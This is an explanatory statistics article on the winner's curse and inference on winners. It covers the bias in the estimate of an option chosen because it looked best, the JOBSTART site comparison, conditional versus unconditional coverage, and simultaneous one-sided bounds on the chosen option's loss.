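# Inference on winners: bounding the true loss of an option chosen because it looked best

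## Why the option that looks best is worse than it looks

When people compare several options using imperfect measurements and pick the one with the best result, that result is on average too good. Suppose a school district tries five reading programmes and adopts the one with the largest gain in test scores. Part of the winner's lead is real and part of it is luck, and the luck won't be there next year. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse. Inference on winners is a set of methods that use the noisy estimates and the choice to produce a corrected estimate of how good the chosen option truly is, or a guaranteed limit on it. The name comes from *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018), whose final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024.

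Choosing the option that looks best may be sensible, but the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that a naive estimate of what that option will deliver is too optimistic.

### Where the names come from

AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine, traces the term "winner's curse" to a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who worked for the oil company Atlantic Richfield. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their argument. Several companies bid for the drilling rights to a tract that is worth the same to all of them. Each has its own expert's estimate of that value, and the estimates are right on average but vary a great deal. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to be a company whose expert guessed too high. Thaler distinguishes two forms of the curse. The winner may pay more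 than the tract is worth, or the tract may be worth less than the expert estimated. The second form can occur even when the winner makes a profit, and it is the one that carries over to statistics, where there may be no price and the only error is in the estimate.

An experiment Thaler describes shows how strong the effect can be. Bazerman and Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions among business students, selling jars of coins and small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average guess at a jar's value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

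Statisticians had already studied how to make the choice itself. Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, showed how many observations an experimenter needs to rank several populations correctly with a desired probability, when their true means differ by specified amounts. This work grew into the field of ranking and selection, which, according to Milton and Rizvi, has mostly followed either Bechhofer or a 1956 approach by Gupta that selects a subset of the options. The field is mainly concerned with whether the experimenter finds the best option, such as the best drug or fertiliser. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied how good the selected option turns out to be when decision analysts rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one. They showed that anyone who takes those estimates at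 face value should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

### The set-up

There are m options, and option i has a true value vᵢ, with higher values better. Nobody observes vᵢ. The chooser has an estimate Xᵢ, which is the true value plus a random error:

Xᵢ = vᵢ + σᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σᵢ is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. Because zᵢ averages zero, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that Xᵢ would average vᵢ over many repetitions of the same study. Estimates from randomised trials fit this description quite well, because an average over many participants has an approximately normal error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many participants.

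The chooser picks option k, the one with the largest estimate. The quantity of interest is its true value, vₖ, which need not be the highest true value among the options.

Standard methods work for a single option chosen before seeing any data. The interval from Xᵢ − 1.96σᵢ to Xᵢ + 1.96σᵢ, called a 95% confidence interval, contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. The share of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value is its coverage, and the multiplier 1.96 is the critical value. Someone concerned only that the option is worse than it looks can use a one-sided bound instead, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the unfavourable side and so allows a smaller critical value. The true value is at least Xᵢ − 1.645σᵢ in 95% of repetitions.

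Many applications count losses (errors, costs, deaths) instead of values. Loss is the negative of value, so a lower bound on value gives an upper bound on loss. If an option has an estimated value of 10 with a standard error of 2, the one-sided lower bound on its value is 6.71, and the upper bound on its loss is −6.71. Picking the lowest estimated loss is the same as picking the highest estimated value, so the winner's curse makes the estimated loss too low.

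### How large the overstatement is

That the chosen option's estimate is too high on average follows from a short argument, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out. Let t be the option that is truly best. Then

Xₖ − vₖ ≥ Xₖ − vₜ ≥ Xₜ − vₜ

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than t, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than k. The last expression is the error in the estimate for one fixed option, which averages zero, so the first expression, the overstatement for the chosen option, averages zero or more. This holds whenever the estimates are unbiased, even if the errors are not normally distributed or independent. The average overstatement is zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate.

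The size of the overstatement depends on how many options there are and how close their true losses are. The simplest case to calculate is when all the options are equally good, which Smith and Winkler remark is also, in a sense, the worst case. The chosen option is then the one with the largest error in its favor. If the errors are independent and the standard errors are equal, the average overstatement is the standard error times the expected maximum of m standard normal draws, where m is the number of options.

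In the same setting, the ordinary one-sided bound fails for the chosen option whenever the largest of the m errors exceeds 1.645 standard errors. Each error stays below that limit with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95^m.

| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement, in standard errors | Actual coverage of an ordinary one-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% |
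| 2 | 0.56 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 86% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 36% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6% |

The overstatement grows slowly, by just under one standard error between 10 options and 100. The bound becomes unreliable much faster, because its margin stays at 1.645 standard errors while the largest error grows past it. With 100 equally good options, the ordinary bound for the winner will almost always be wrong.

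Positively correlated errors reduce the overstatement. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but none gains an advantage over the others. If the errors are perfectly correlated and equal in size, and the options are equally good, the overstatement disappears. Negatively correlated errors increase the overstatement.

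Real differences between the options help as well, though less than one might hope. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values are evenly spaced, each estimated with a standard error of 1. Their 2006 article understated the resulting bias because of a programming error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave the right figures. (The wrong ones still circulate; Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them.)

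| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Average overstatement, in standard errors | Chance of choosing the truly best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the middle row, where neighbouring options are one standard error apart, the chooser finds the best option almost three times in four, but the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard error on average. The original article had put the average overestimate at 0.22.

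### The JOBSTART trial

Andrews and colleagues build their account around JOBSTART, an American programme for school dropouts aged 17 to 21 with poor reading skills. It offered basic education, job training, support services and help in finding work at 13 sites between 1985 and 1988. MDRC, the research organisation that developed and evaluated it, randomly assigned applicants to the programme or a control group and followed them for four years. Over the last two of those years, participants earned about $400 a year more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. At the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, however, the gain over the same two years totalled more than $6,000, "far larger than at any other site".

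The table gives the estimated effect on earnings in the third and fourth years at each site, sorted from best to worst.

| Site | People in the sample | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Employment Training, San Jose | 167 | $6,547 | $1,496 |
| Atlanta Job Corps | 69 | $2,093 | $2,288 |
| BSA, New York City | 117 | $1,424 | $1,768 |
| East LA Skills Center | 106 | $1,343 | $1,736 |
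| Allentown, Buffalo | 135 | $904 | $1,814 |
| Connelley, Pittsburgh | 184 | $785 | $1,682 |
| SET, Corpus Christi | 247 | $485 | $971 |
| EGOS, Denver | 198 | $401 | $1,329 |
| El Centro, Dallas | 179 | $336 | $1,523 |
| LA Job Corps | 231 | −$121 | $1,410 |
| Phoenix Job Corps | 134 | −$1,325 | $1,598 |
| CREC, Hartford | 99 | −$1,370 | $1,860 |
| Chicago Commons | 75 | −$1,417 | $2,168 |

The standard errors may be inaccurate. MDRC's report gave only levels of statistical significance for each site, and the original data are no longer accessible, so Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors under assumptions they call restrictive.

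San Jose had also done well in a separate trial with single mothers, and the U.S. Department of Labor decided to test whether others could copy it. Between 1995 and 1999, a new evaluation assigned more than 1,400 young people at 12 sites to the San Jose model or to a control group. Miller, Bos and colleagues (2005), in *The Challenge of Repeating Success in a Changing World*, reported no effect on employment or earnings across those sites. The estimated effect on earnings in the third and fourth years, the period that matches the table, was −$1,135 (standard error $1,315). Only four of the 12 sites put the full model into practice, and the estimate there was no better, at −$1,556 (standard error $2,607).

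Miller and colleagues offer several reasons for the disappointing result. The new participants included high-school graduates and were easier to employ than the original dropouts. The economy was stronger, so members of the control group found decent jobs on their own, and by then they could also get similar training elsewhere. Andrews and colleagues add another possible reason. The Department of Labor had picked San Jose partly because its estimate was the highest of 13 noisy estimates, so some disappointment was to be expected even if nothing had changed.

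To see how much, they ran simulations. Each one starts with an assumed true effect for each of the 13 sites, adds random errors of the size given in the table, picks the site with the highest estimate, and compares that estimate and its ordinary 95% interval with the site's assumed true effect. The assumed true effects are the 13 published estimates multiplied by a single scaling factor, which is 1 if the estimates are exactly right and 0 if no programme has any effect.

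With a factor of 0, the chosen site's estimate is too high in more than 99.9% of simulations. It can be too low only if all 13 errors are negative, which has a 1 in 8,192 chance. The median overstatement is more than $2,750, and the ordinary 95% interval contains the true value less than 75% of the time.

It's implausible that all 13 programmes were useless, but a factor of 1 is implausible too, because noise makes the estimates vary more than the true effects. The variance of the 13 estimates is about 4.2 million (in squared dollars), and the squared standard errors average about 2.9 million, which leaves roughly a third of the variance for real differences between the sites. The standard deviation of the true effects is therefore a bit under 0.6 times that of the estimates, and Andrews and colleagues arrive at their preferred factor, slightly above 0.5, in this way. At that value, the chosen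 site's estimate is too high nearly 90% of the time, by a median of nearly $2,000, and the ordinary interval covers the true effect less than 82% of the time. An official who selected a site this way and promised Congress its estimated gain would usually promise too much, by more than most of the effects in the table.

The distortion shrinks as the factor rises, and the ordinary methods look quite reliable from about 1.5 upwards. At the preferred factor, San Jose's true lead over Atlanta would be about $2,500, which is less than the standard error of the difference between the two estimates (about $2,700). Atlanta's estimate is so imprecise that it can come out ahead by chance, and when it does, its error is large. At a factor of 1.5, the lead is about $6,700 and Atlanta rarely comes out ahead.

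The actual San Jose estimate is less worrying than the average simulation. It is almost three of its own standard errors above the runner-up's estimate, so the corrected intervals of Andrews and colleagues barely differ from the ordinary one, and they conclude that the winner's curse alone can't account for the failed replication.

### Why more data does not remove the problem

Collecting more data does not always solve this problem. If one option is truly better than the rest, then with enough data it will win almost every time and the bias will vanish. But Andrews and colleagues point out that at any sample size, some options can lie close enough together to behave like ties, and for those the ordinary interval remains unreliable. Its reliability depends on the gap between the leading options divided by the standard error.

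With two options the relation has a simple formula. If both estimates have standard error σ and independent errors, and the true values differ by g, the average overstatement of the winner is

0.564 × σ × exp(−g² / 4σ²)

When g is zero, this gives the 0.56 standard errors in the first table. Take two programmes whose true effects differ by $500, each measured with a standard error of $2,000. The winner's estimate is then too high by about $1,110 on average. With four times as many participants, the standard error falls to $1,000 and the overstatement to $530. With 16 times as many, the overstatement falls to $220. With 64 times as many, which few experimenters can afford, the standard error is $250 and the overstatement is about $50, or a fifth of a standard error.

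Each increase in sample size shrinks the overstatement in dollars, but it also narrows the confidence interval. In this example, quadrupling the sample halves both the overstatement and the width of the interval, so the interval misses the truth about as often as before. A narrower interval therefore doesn't indicate a safer conclusion until the standard error is well below the gap.

Near ties are common partly because people rarely run an expensive comparison when one option is obviously superior. They compare variants that all survived an earlier round of judgement, which tends to leave differences that are small next to the noise. The gap that matters is between the true values, which nobody sees. The gaps between the estimates are wider on average, as the JOBSTART variances show, so when an option seems well ahead, much of its lead may come from the errors that put it first.

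## Deciding which quantity to bound and what the guarantee covers

The winner's curse concerns the gap between the winning estimate, Xₖ, and the true value of the option that won, vₖ. We can also compare the estimate with vₜ, the true value of the best option. The difference between the two true values, vₜ − vₖ, is the regret, the value lost by not picking the best option.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, link the three with an identity:

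(Xₖ − vₖ) − (Xₖ − vₜ) = vₜ − vₖ

The chosen option's estimate can be compared with its own true value or with the best option's true value. The first error minus the second equals the regret, which is how far the chosen option's true value falls below the best option's. Suppose reading programme A truly raises test scores by 10 points and programme B by 8. A trial estimates A's gain at 9 and B's at 12, so the district adopts B. The estimate of 12 is 4 points too high for B and 2 points too high for A, the best programme, so the regret is 2 points.

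The true values of the chosen option and the best option also differ on average. Take two options whose true values are one standard error apart, with independent errors of equal size. The worse one has the higher estimate 24% of the time, so the average regret is 0.24 standard errors. On average, the winning estimate is 0.44 standard errors above the true value of the chosen option and 0.20 above that of the best option. Correcting the estimate to be right on average for the chosen option makes it 0.24 standard errors too low, on average, for the best one. No single corrected figure can be right on average for both unless the chooser always finds the best option.

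### Who needs which quantity

Anyone forecasting results after adoption needs vₖ, because people will get the chosen option. A funder asking what is achievable needs vₜ, because if even the best of five programmes gains almost nothing, the whole line of work may not deserve more money. Regret matters to someone judging the choice itself or deciding how large a trial to run before choosing. It depends only on which option the chooser picked, so correcting the estimate afterwards cannot change it. Bounding regret requires comparing the chosen option with rivals that may be better.

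Berman and colleagues match vₖ with a researcher running a mega-study, a single large trial of many interventions, who wants to know what the winner will deliver as public policy. They match vₜ with a firm running a champion-challenger test, which compares new variants with a well-tuned default. The second match is hard to accept, since a firm that switches gets the challenger it picked, so its gain is that challenger's value minus the default's. The choice may matter little in practice, because Berman and colleagues expect most challengers to have no effect, and vₖ and vₜ are equal when the options are equally good.

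Most of the literature on winners bounds vₖ, the true value of the selected option. The statistician Philip Dawid made an early argument for doing so in a 1994 paper on selection and Bayesian inference. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, retells the paper's simplest example, in which a grower selects the crop variety with the highest average yield in a trial for future use and then wants to know its true yield. Andrews and colleagues cite Dawid and add that a statement about the best option's value would not in general identify which option that is. For example, an official could learn that some JOBSTART site raised earnings by at least $3,000 without learning which site to copy.

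A lower bound on the chosen option's value, vₖ, is also useful to the funder. The best option's value, vₜ, is never below vₖ, so any lower bound on vₖ is a lower bound on vₜ too. But a lower bound on vₜ may not hold for vₖ, and an upper bound on vₖ may not hold for vₜ.

Andrews and colleagues list three uses for a bound on vₖ: ordinary scientific evaluation, working out why a policy disappointed, and forecasting. They don't list improving the choice. If the chooser switches to another option after seeing the corrected figures, the rule for choosing has changed and the correction no longer matches it.

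A forecast of a follow-up study's result must also account for the follow-up estimate's own error. For San Jose and its 12-site replication, the two standard errors combine to about $1,990. Without a correction for selection, which hardly matters here because San Jose's lead is large, the 95% forecast interval for the replication estimate runs from about $2,600 to $10,500, far above the −$1,135 that the replication found. Andrews and colleagues' selection-corrected forecast intervals also contain only positive values.

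### Two meanings of coverage

The best option's value is a fixed number, but the winner's value, vₖ, depends on the data, because a different option might win if the study were repeated. Coverage can therefore mean two things. Let C be the interval reported for the winner, and α the permitted chance of error, which is 5% for a 95% interval.

Unconditional coverage: Pr(vₖ ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α

Conditional coverage: Pr(vₖ ∈ C | k = i) ≥ 1 − α, for every option i

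Both guarantees must hold whatever the true values are. Unconditional coverage is the rate over all repetitions of the study, and conditional coverage is the rate over only the repetitions in which option i won. For a one-sided bound on value, the confidence set C contains everything above the lower limit.

Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage. The overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how often each option wins:

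Pr(vₖ ∈ C) = Σᵢ Pr(vₖ ∈ C | k = i) × Pr(k = i) ≥ (1 − α) × Σᵢ Pr(k = i) = 1 − α

The last step holds because some option always wins, so the probabilities of winning add up to 1.

The converse does not hold, as a simulation by Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, shows. One option has a true value of 4, the others have a true value of 0, and every standard error is 1. In each of 2,000 simulated datasets, Neufeld and colleagues compute two 90% intervals for the winner, the ordinary one and one with the Bonferroni correction, which widens every option's interval until all of them contain their true values at once with at least 90% probability. The shares in the second column follow from the paper's coverage figures.

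| Datasets counted | Share of datasets | Coverage, Bonferroni interval | Coverage, ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 98.3% | 85.2% |
| The best option won | about 91% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Another option won | about 9% | 81.1% | 0% |

The Bonferroni interval easily meets the unconditional requirement but fails the conditional one. An option with a true value of 0 can win only through a large upward error in its estimate, and that error also pushes its interval too high.

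### When each guarantee is wanted

Neufeld and colleagues prefer conditional coverage for this reason. With the Bonferroni interval, they write, someone who adopts the wrong programme is "wrong twice", first about which programme is best and then about what the adopted one will achieve. This is a real defect, but the double error occurs in only about 1.7% of all datasets here (19% of 9%), and the interval guarantees only an overall error rate below 10%. How much the defect matters depends on whether anyone will see those cases separately from the rest.

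Andrews and colleagues make this precise with a variable S, which equals 1 when a result counts (because somebody publishes it or carries it out) and 0 otherwise. They assume that S depends on the data only through which option won. Suppose that in the simulation above, the option worth 4 is standard practice and a journal publishes only when another option wins. Every published interval then comes from the bottom row of the table, where the Bonferroni interval has 81% coverage and the ordinary one has 0%, although both are labeled 90%.

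A statistician who knew the journal's rule could correct for it. Without that knowledge, the interval has to work for every possible rule, including one that counts only wins by option i. Under that rule, coverage given S = 1 is the same as coverage given k = i, so conditional coverage is necessary. It is also sufficient, because coverage under any rule of this kind is an average of conditional coverage rates that are each high enough.

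*"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) argues that conditional coverage should be the normal aim for estimates from analyses that researchers did not register in advance, because people report or act on those estimates only in some circumstances.

The interval must also account for reporting rules that depend on more than which option won. If researchers publish only statistically significant winners, they can rank options by estimate divided by standard error and add a dummy option fixed at 1.96, which wins when no real option is significant. Conditioning on which option won then accounts for the significance rule. If a press office announces only estimated gains above $5,000, the interval must also be valid conditional on the estimate exceeding that threshold, and Andrews and colleagues extend their method to such cases.

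The stronger guarantee, coverage conditional on which option won, can require very wide intervals. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) proves that an interval has infinite expected width if its coverage, given the winner, is exactly the stated level for all true values. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) raises a different objection, about hypothesis testing. It argues that for every conditional method there is an unconditional one that rejects all the same hypotheses and possibly more. That is a good reason to avoid conditioning when the audience sees every result, but a weaker one when a reader sees only the cases in which a particular option won.

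Andrews and colleagues recommend unconditional coverage as the default and conditional coverage when there is a specific selection to guard against. The default seems right for a district or firm that will adopt and report on whichever option wins, but less suitable for published research, where outsiders rarely know what would have been reported if the results had been different.

### A decision model behind the two requirements

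Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Online Appendix for Inference on Winners*, derive the coverage requirement from a two-stage decision problem. A decision-maker first chooses an option, then reports an interval for its value. The first stage has absolute priority, so the decision-maker never picks a worse option just because its value is easier to estimate precisely. One way to justify this priority is to suppose that different people handle the two stages, and the person choosing doesn't care about the report.

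The reporter pays a penalty with two parts:

penalty = f(length of the interval) + 1 if the interval misses vₖ

The function f is never negative, never decreases as the interval gets longer, and equals α for an infinitely long interval. The reporter is cautious and doesn't know the true values, so they use a minimax rule, which minimizes the worst-case average penalty.

One available rule is to always report the entire number line, which never misses and has a penalty of exactly α. The minimax rule must do at least as well in its worst case, so its average penalty is at most α for every true value. The length part of the penalty cannot be negative, so the probability of a miss is also at most α, which is unconditional coverage.

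In the second version of the model, the penalty counts only when S = 1, and the reporter doesn't know how S depends on the winner. The worst case includes the possibility that S = 1 only when option i wins, so the same argument gives coverage conditional on i winning, for each i.

The model gives little support for the choice of a 95% level or of vₖ as the target, because it assumes both. The level comes from the penalty it sets for an infinitely long interval, and the target comes from penalizing misses of vₖ. Someone who cared about vₜ could use a similar model to get coverage of vₜ. The argument does show that a cautious reporter who cares about vₖ, and can always fall back on an uninformative answer, will meet the coverage requirement. But coverage alone doesn't make a report good, since the whole number line has perfect coverage and is useless.

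### One side or two

A one-sided bound is enough when the only mistake that matters is adopting something worse than it appeared. *Certified Decisions* (2025) studies an analyst who recommends an action and attaches an upper bound R on its loss, with the guarantee

Pr(loss of the recommended action ≤ R) ≥ 1 − α

A cautious decision-maker then accepts or rejects the recommendation. If R is low, either the loss is low or an event with probability at most α has occurred. If the alternative is a fallback with a known loss, the decision-maker needs only R, because an upper limit on how good the action might be would not change the decision.

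The one-sided bound supports only one kind of conclusion, however. Suppose a reading programme is worth its cost if it gains at least 5 points, and the lower bound on its gain is 4. The district can't be confident that the programme is worthwhile, but it can't conclude that the programme is a waste of money either, because the true gain could be 8. It would need an upper bound below 5 to conclude that. Scientific reports usually need both bounds for this reason, and so does a planner for whom underestimating demand is as harmful as overestimating it. Bounding regret requires an upper bound for the rivals as well as a lower bound for the chosen option.

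The analyst should choose between an upper and a lower bound before seeing the data. Someone who puts the whole 5% error rate on whichever side turns out to be more interesting can be wrong up to 10% of the time.

### Choosing on one measure and bounding another

Sometimes people choose an option by one measure but want to know about another. Andrews and colleagues give the example of choosing a JOBSTART site by its results for all participants and then asking about its effect on women. Let wᵢ be the true effect on women at site i, and Yᵢ the estimate of it. The chooser still picks the site k with the largest Xᵢ, but the target is now wₖ. Both definitions of coverage still apply, with wₖ in place of vₖ.

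The winner's curse carries over to Yₖ to the extent that its error is related to the error in Xₖ. If the sites' errors are independent of one another, and the relation is the same at every site, then

average overstatement of Yₖ = b × average overstatement of Xₖ

where b is the covariance of Xᵢ and Yᵢ divided by the variance of Xᵢ. It measures how far the error in Yᵢ moves, on average, for each unit of error in Xᵢ.

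When women's earnings vary as much as men's, b equals 1, whatever share of the participants are women. The overall estimate is a weighted average of the estimates for women and men, and an overall error of $100 comes, on average, with an error of $100 in each group. The winner's estimate for women is therefore too high by the same number of dollars, on average, as its estimate for everyone. The estimate for women has a larger standard error, though, so its bias is smaller relative to the noise. With ten equally good sites and equal numbers of women and men, the winner's average bias is 1.54 standard errors for all participants and 1.09 for women, each in units of that estimate's own standard error. The ordinary one-sided 95% bound covers the truth about 75% of the time for women and 60% for everyone.

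If the two errors are unrelated, perhaps because the estimates come from different people, b is zero and Yₖ needs no correction. If they are negatively related, Yₖ is too low on average. The two measures can also be the same outcome at different times. In an example from *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, both true effects are zero, the errors of the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and researchers report the second estimate only if the first is not negative. The reported estimates are then about 0.4 standard errors too high on average, even though the selection used only the first estimate.

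The same framework covers choosing an option by statistical significance and reporting the size of its effect, or choosing by an index of several outcomes and reporting one of them. It doesn't directly cover rules with side conditions, such as choosing the site with the largest earnings gain among those that did not reduce the number of participants passing a high-school equivalency exam. Andrews and colleagues provide general results for such rules, but applying them requires working out the details for each case.

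A valid bound on wₖ also does not establish whether the site was a good choice for women. The site that is truly best overall may be mediocre for women, and more data would not change that, because the chooser was looking for the best site overall.

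## The one-sided bound on the chosen option's loss

The simplest valid bound works out how large the luckiest of all m errors is likely to be, and adds that much to the winner's estimated loss. Write ℓᵢ for the true loss of option i and Lᵢ for its estimated loss, so that ℓᵢ = −vᵢ and Lᵢ = −Xᵢ. The set-up then reads

Lᵢ = ℓᵢ − σᵢzᵢ

A positive error zᵢ makes option i look better than it is, by σᵢzᵢ. The chosen option k has the smallest estimated loss, and the proposed bound on its true loss is

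ℓₖ ≤ Lₖ + cσₖ

This fails exactly when zₖ is greater than c. The chosen option is one of the m, so its error can exceed c only if at least one of the m errors does:

Pr(the bound fails) = Pr(zₖ > c) ≤ Pr(largest zᵢ > c)

The analyst picks c so that the right-hand side equals α. This makes c the 1 − α quantile of the largest error, meaning that the largest of the m errors stays below c in a share 1 − α of repetitions. The argument does not depend on how the chooser arrived at k, so the bound still holds if the chooser switches to another of the m options. Statisticians call it a simultaneous bound because the bounds for all m options hold together with probability 1 − α. They call it a projection bound when only the winner's bound is used.

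If the m errors are independent and normal, each stays below c with probability Φ(c), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and all m stay below c with probability Φ(c)^m. Setting Φ(c)^m equal to 0.95 gives the critical values in the table. The last column, the squared ratio of the critical value to 1.645, is the factor by which each option's sample must grow to keep the margin as narrow as it would be for a single option.

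| Options compared | Critical value for a 95% bound | Sample size needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 2.32 | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.4 times |
| 20 | 2.80 | 2.9 times |
| 50 | 3.08 | 3.5 times |
| 100 | 3.28 | 4.0 times |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 5.6 times |

The 13 JOBSTART sites had separate participants and separate control groups, so their errors are independent and the critical value is 2.657. San Jose's estimated gain was $6,547, with a standard error of $1,496. The ordinary one-sided lower limit on the true gain is $4,086, and the corrected limit is $2,571. Expressed as a loss, the estimate is −$6,547 and the corrected upper bound is −$2,571.

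A two-sided interval gives a weaker lower limit than a one-sided bound. Andrews and colleagues report a two-sided projection interval for San Jose of $2,232 to $10,862. Someone who only wants to know whether the programme is worth copying can drop the upper limit, which raises the lower one by about $340.

The m in the formula must count every option compared, including those not reported. Fuentes, Casella and Wells (2018), in *Confidence intervals for the means of the selected populations*, warn against the common mistake of correcting for the number of options selected instead. Suppose a researcher compares 100 equally good options, reports the top five, and corrects for five. The critical value is then 2.33, and all five one-sided bounds hold together only 37% of the time.

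### Why the critical value grows so slowly

Going from one option to 100 doubles the critical value, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a fifth. The reason is the shape of the normal tail. For large c, a single error exceeds c with a probability of about

exp(−c²/2) / (c√(2π))

Multiplying by m gives roughly the chance that any of the m errors does. Setting the product equal to α and taking natural logarithms gives

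c² ≈ 2 log m + 2 log(1/α) − 2 log(c√(2π))

The last two terms partly cancel and barely change as m grows, so c grows like the square root of 2 log m. For 1,000 options, that square root is 3.72 and the true critical value is 3.88. For a million options, they are 5.26 and 5.32.

Adding a few more candidates to an already large comparison widens the bound very little, since the first few candidates widen it most. This holds only if the errors have thin tails, as normal errors do, and the assumption matters more when m is large. With 1,000 options, each option's bound can fail no more than about once in 20,000 repetitions, and the normal approximation to an average is least accurate that far into the tail.

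Estimating the standard errors adds further uncertainty. When all options share one unknown variance, Fuentes and colleagues average the coverage formula over the possible errors in the variance estimate. This makes the critical value somewhat larger when samples are small.

### No smaller fixed margin is safe

The derivation replaced the chosen option's error with the largest error, which loses nothing when the two are the same. This happens when all the true losses are equal and so are the standard errors, because the chosen option is then the one with the largest error. The bound fails whenever that error exceeds c, which happens with probability exactly α. With a smaller c, the bound would fail more often than that, and we can't rule this case out in advance because we don't know the true losses.

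With unequal standard errors, as in JOBSTART, the worst case is slightly different. If the true losses are equal, the winner is the option with the largest σᵢzᵢ, which is often a noisy option with a moderate zᵢ, so the bound fails less than 5% of the time. The worst case arises when the noisier options are truly worse by just the right amount, so that for some number A every option has

ℓᵢ = A + cσᵢ

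An option's estimated loss then falls below A exactly when its error exceeds c. If any estimate is below A, so is the winner's, because the winner has the smallest estimate. The bound therefore fails again whenever any error exceeds c, even if the errors are correlated. No multiplier below the 1 − α quantile of the largest error can guarantee the stated coverage.

The proof applies to a critical value that is fixed in advance, so methods that first use the data to exclude options that are clearly worse could improve on it. The fixed bound is too cautious when one option is far ahead. With ten options and a clear leader, the winner is nearly always the same option, and its bound fails 0.5% of the time instead of 5%.

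An analyst could also use the same dollar margin for every option, rather than the same number of standard errors. For JOBSTART that margin would have to be about $4,800 to cover errors at the noisiest sites, Atlanta and Chicago. San Jose's lower limit would then fall from $2,571 to about $1,700. A margin set in standard errors is smaller when the winner is measured fairly precisely and larger when it is one of the noisy options.

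### The other side needs no correction

A lower limit on the chosen option's loss guards against a different mistake, which is believing that the option is worse than it really is. The winner's curse makes this mistake rarer, so the ordinary limit is still valid:

ℓₖ ≥ Lₖ − 1.645σₖ with probability at least 95%

The argument is easiest to follow when the errors are independent and all have the same distribution once divided by their standard errors. Take any threshold t. The chance that the chosen option's error is at or below t is a sum over the options that might win:

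Pr(zₖ ≤ t) = Σᵢ Pr(zᵢ ≤ t) × Pr(k = i | zᵢ ≤ t)

An option's chance of winning rises with its own error. Learning that its error is low therefore makes a win less likely, and Pr(k = i | zᵢ ≤ t) is at most Pr(k = i). Each Pr(zᵢ ≤ t) equals Φ(t), and the chances of winning add up to 1, so

Pr(zₖ ≤ t) ≤ Φ(t)

The winner's error is stochastically larger than an ordinary error, meaning that it is at least as likely to exceed any threshold t. Setting t = −1.645 gives the 95% limit. When ten options are equally good, the winner's error falls below −1.645 only if all ten errors do, which has a probability of about one in ten trillion.

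This reasoning can fail when errors are correlated. Suppose programmes A and B are equally good, A's estimate has a standard error of $1,000 and B's has one of $3,000, and one shared shock causes both errors. A good shock raises B's estimate three times as much as A's, so B wins. A bad shock lowers B's estimate more than A's, so A wins. A's estimate is therefore too low whenever A wins, and the ordinary lower limit on its loss fails in 10% of A's wins instead of 5%.

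This can happen when a rival's estimate rises, on average, by more than one unit for each unit rise in option i's, meaning that the covariance between the two estimates exceeds the variance of option i's. The rival's estimate must then be noisier than option i's and strongly positively correlated with it. The same condition appears in Andrews and colleagues' analysis of what a win implies about the winner's estimate. A win usually implies only that the estimate was high enough to beat the others, but under this condition it can also imply an upper limit on the estimate.

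In the example, though, B's wins make up for A's. The lower limit never fails when B wins, because the shock was then a good one, and the overall failure rate is 5%. That is no accident. The ordinary lower limit keeps its unconditional coverage under any correlation, as a short argument shows. Before seeing any data, let j be the option with the smallest value of ℓᵢ + 1.645σᵢ. Nobody knows which option that is, but it is a fixed one. If the limit fails for the chosen option, then

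Lₖ > ℓₖ + 1.645σₖ ≥ ℓⱼ + 1.645σⱼ

The chosen option has the smallest estimate, so Lⱼ is at least Lₖ and therefore also exceeds ℓⱼ + 1.645σⱼ. The limit for the winner can fail only if the ordinary limit for option j also fails, which happens 5% of the time. Correlation can cause problems on this side only for readers who care about conditional coverage.

### Two-sided intervals for a winner

Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark (2019) prove in *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* that, in the special case of exactly two options, the ordinary two-sided 95% interval for the better-looking one covers its true value at least 95% of the time. The two errors must be symmetric and interchangeable, but they may be correlated. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent, the interval misses 5% of the time, with the chosen option's loss above it 4.94% of the time and below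 it 0.06% of the time. The upper limit on loss therefore fails almost twice as often as the 2.5% a reader might expect.

With three or more options, selection adds more failures on the unfavourable side than it removes on the other, so the interval needs a correction. Venter proposed one in 1988 for a single winner. According to Fuentes and colleagues, he combined two one-sided limits into an asymmetric interval that extends further on the unfavourable side.

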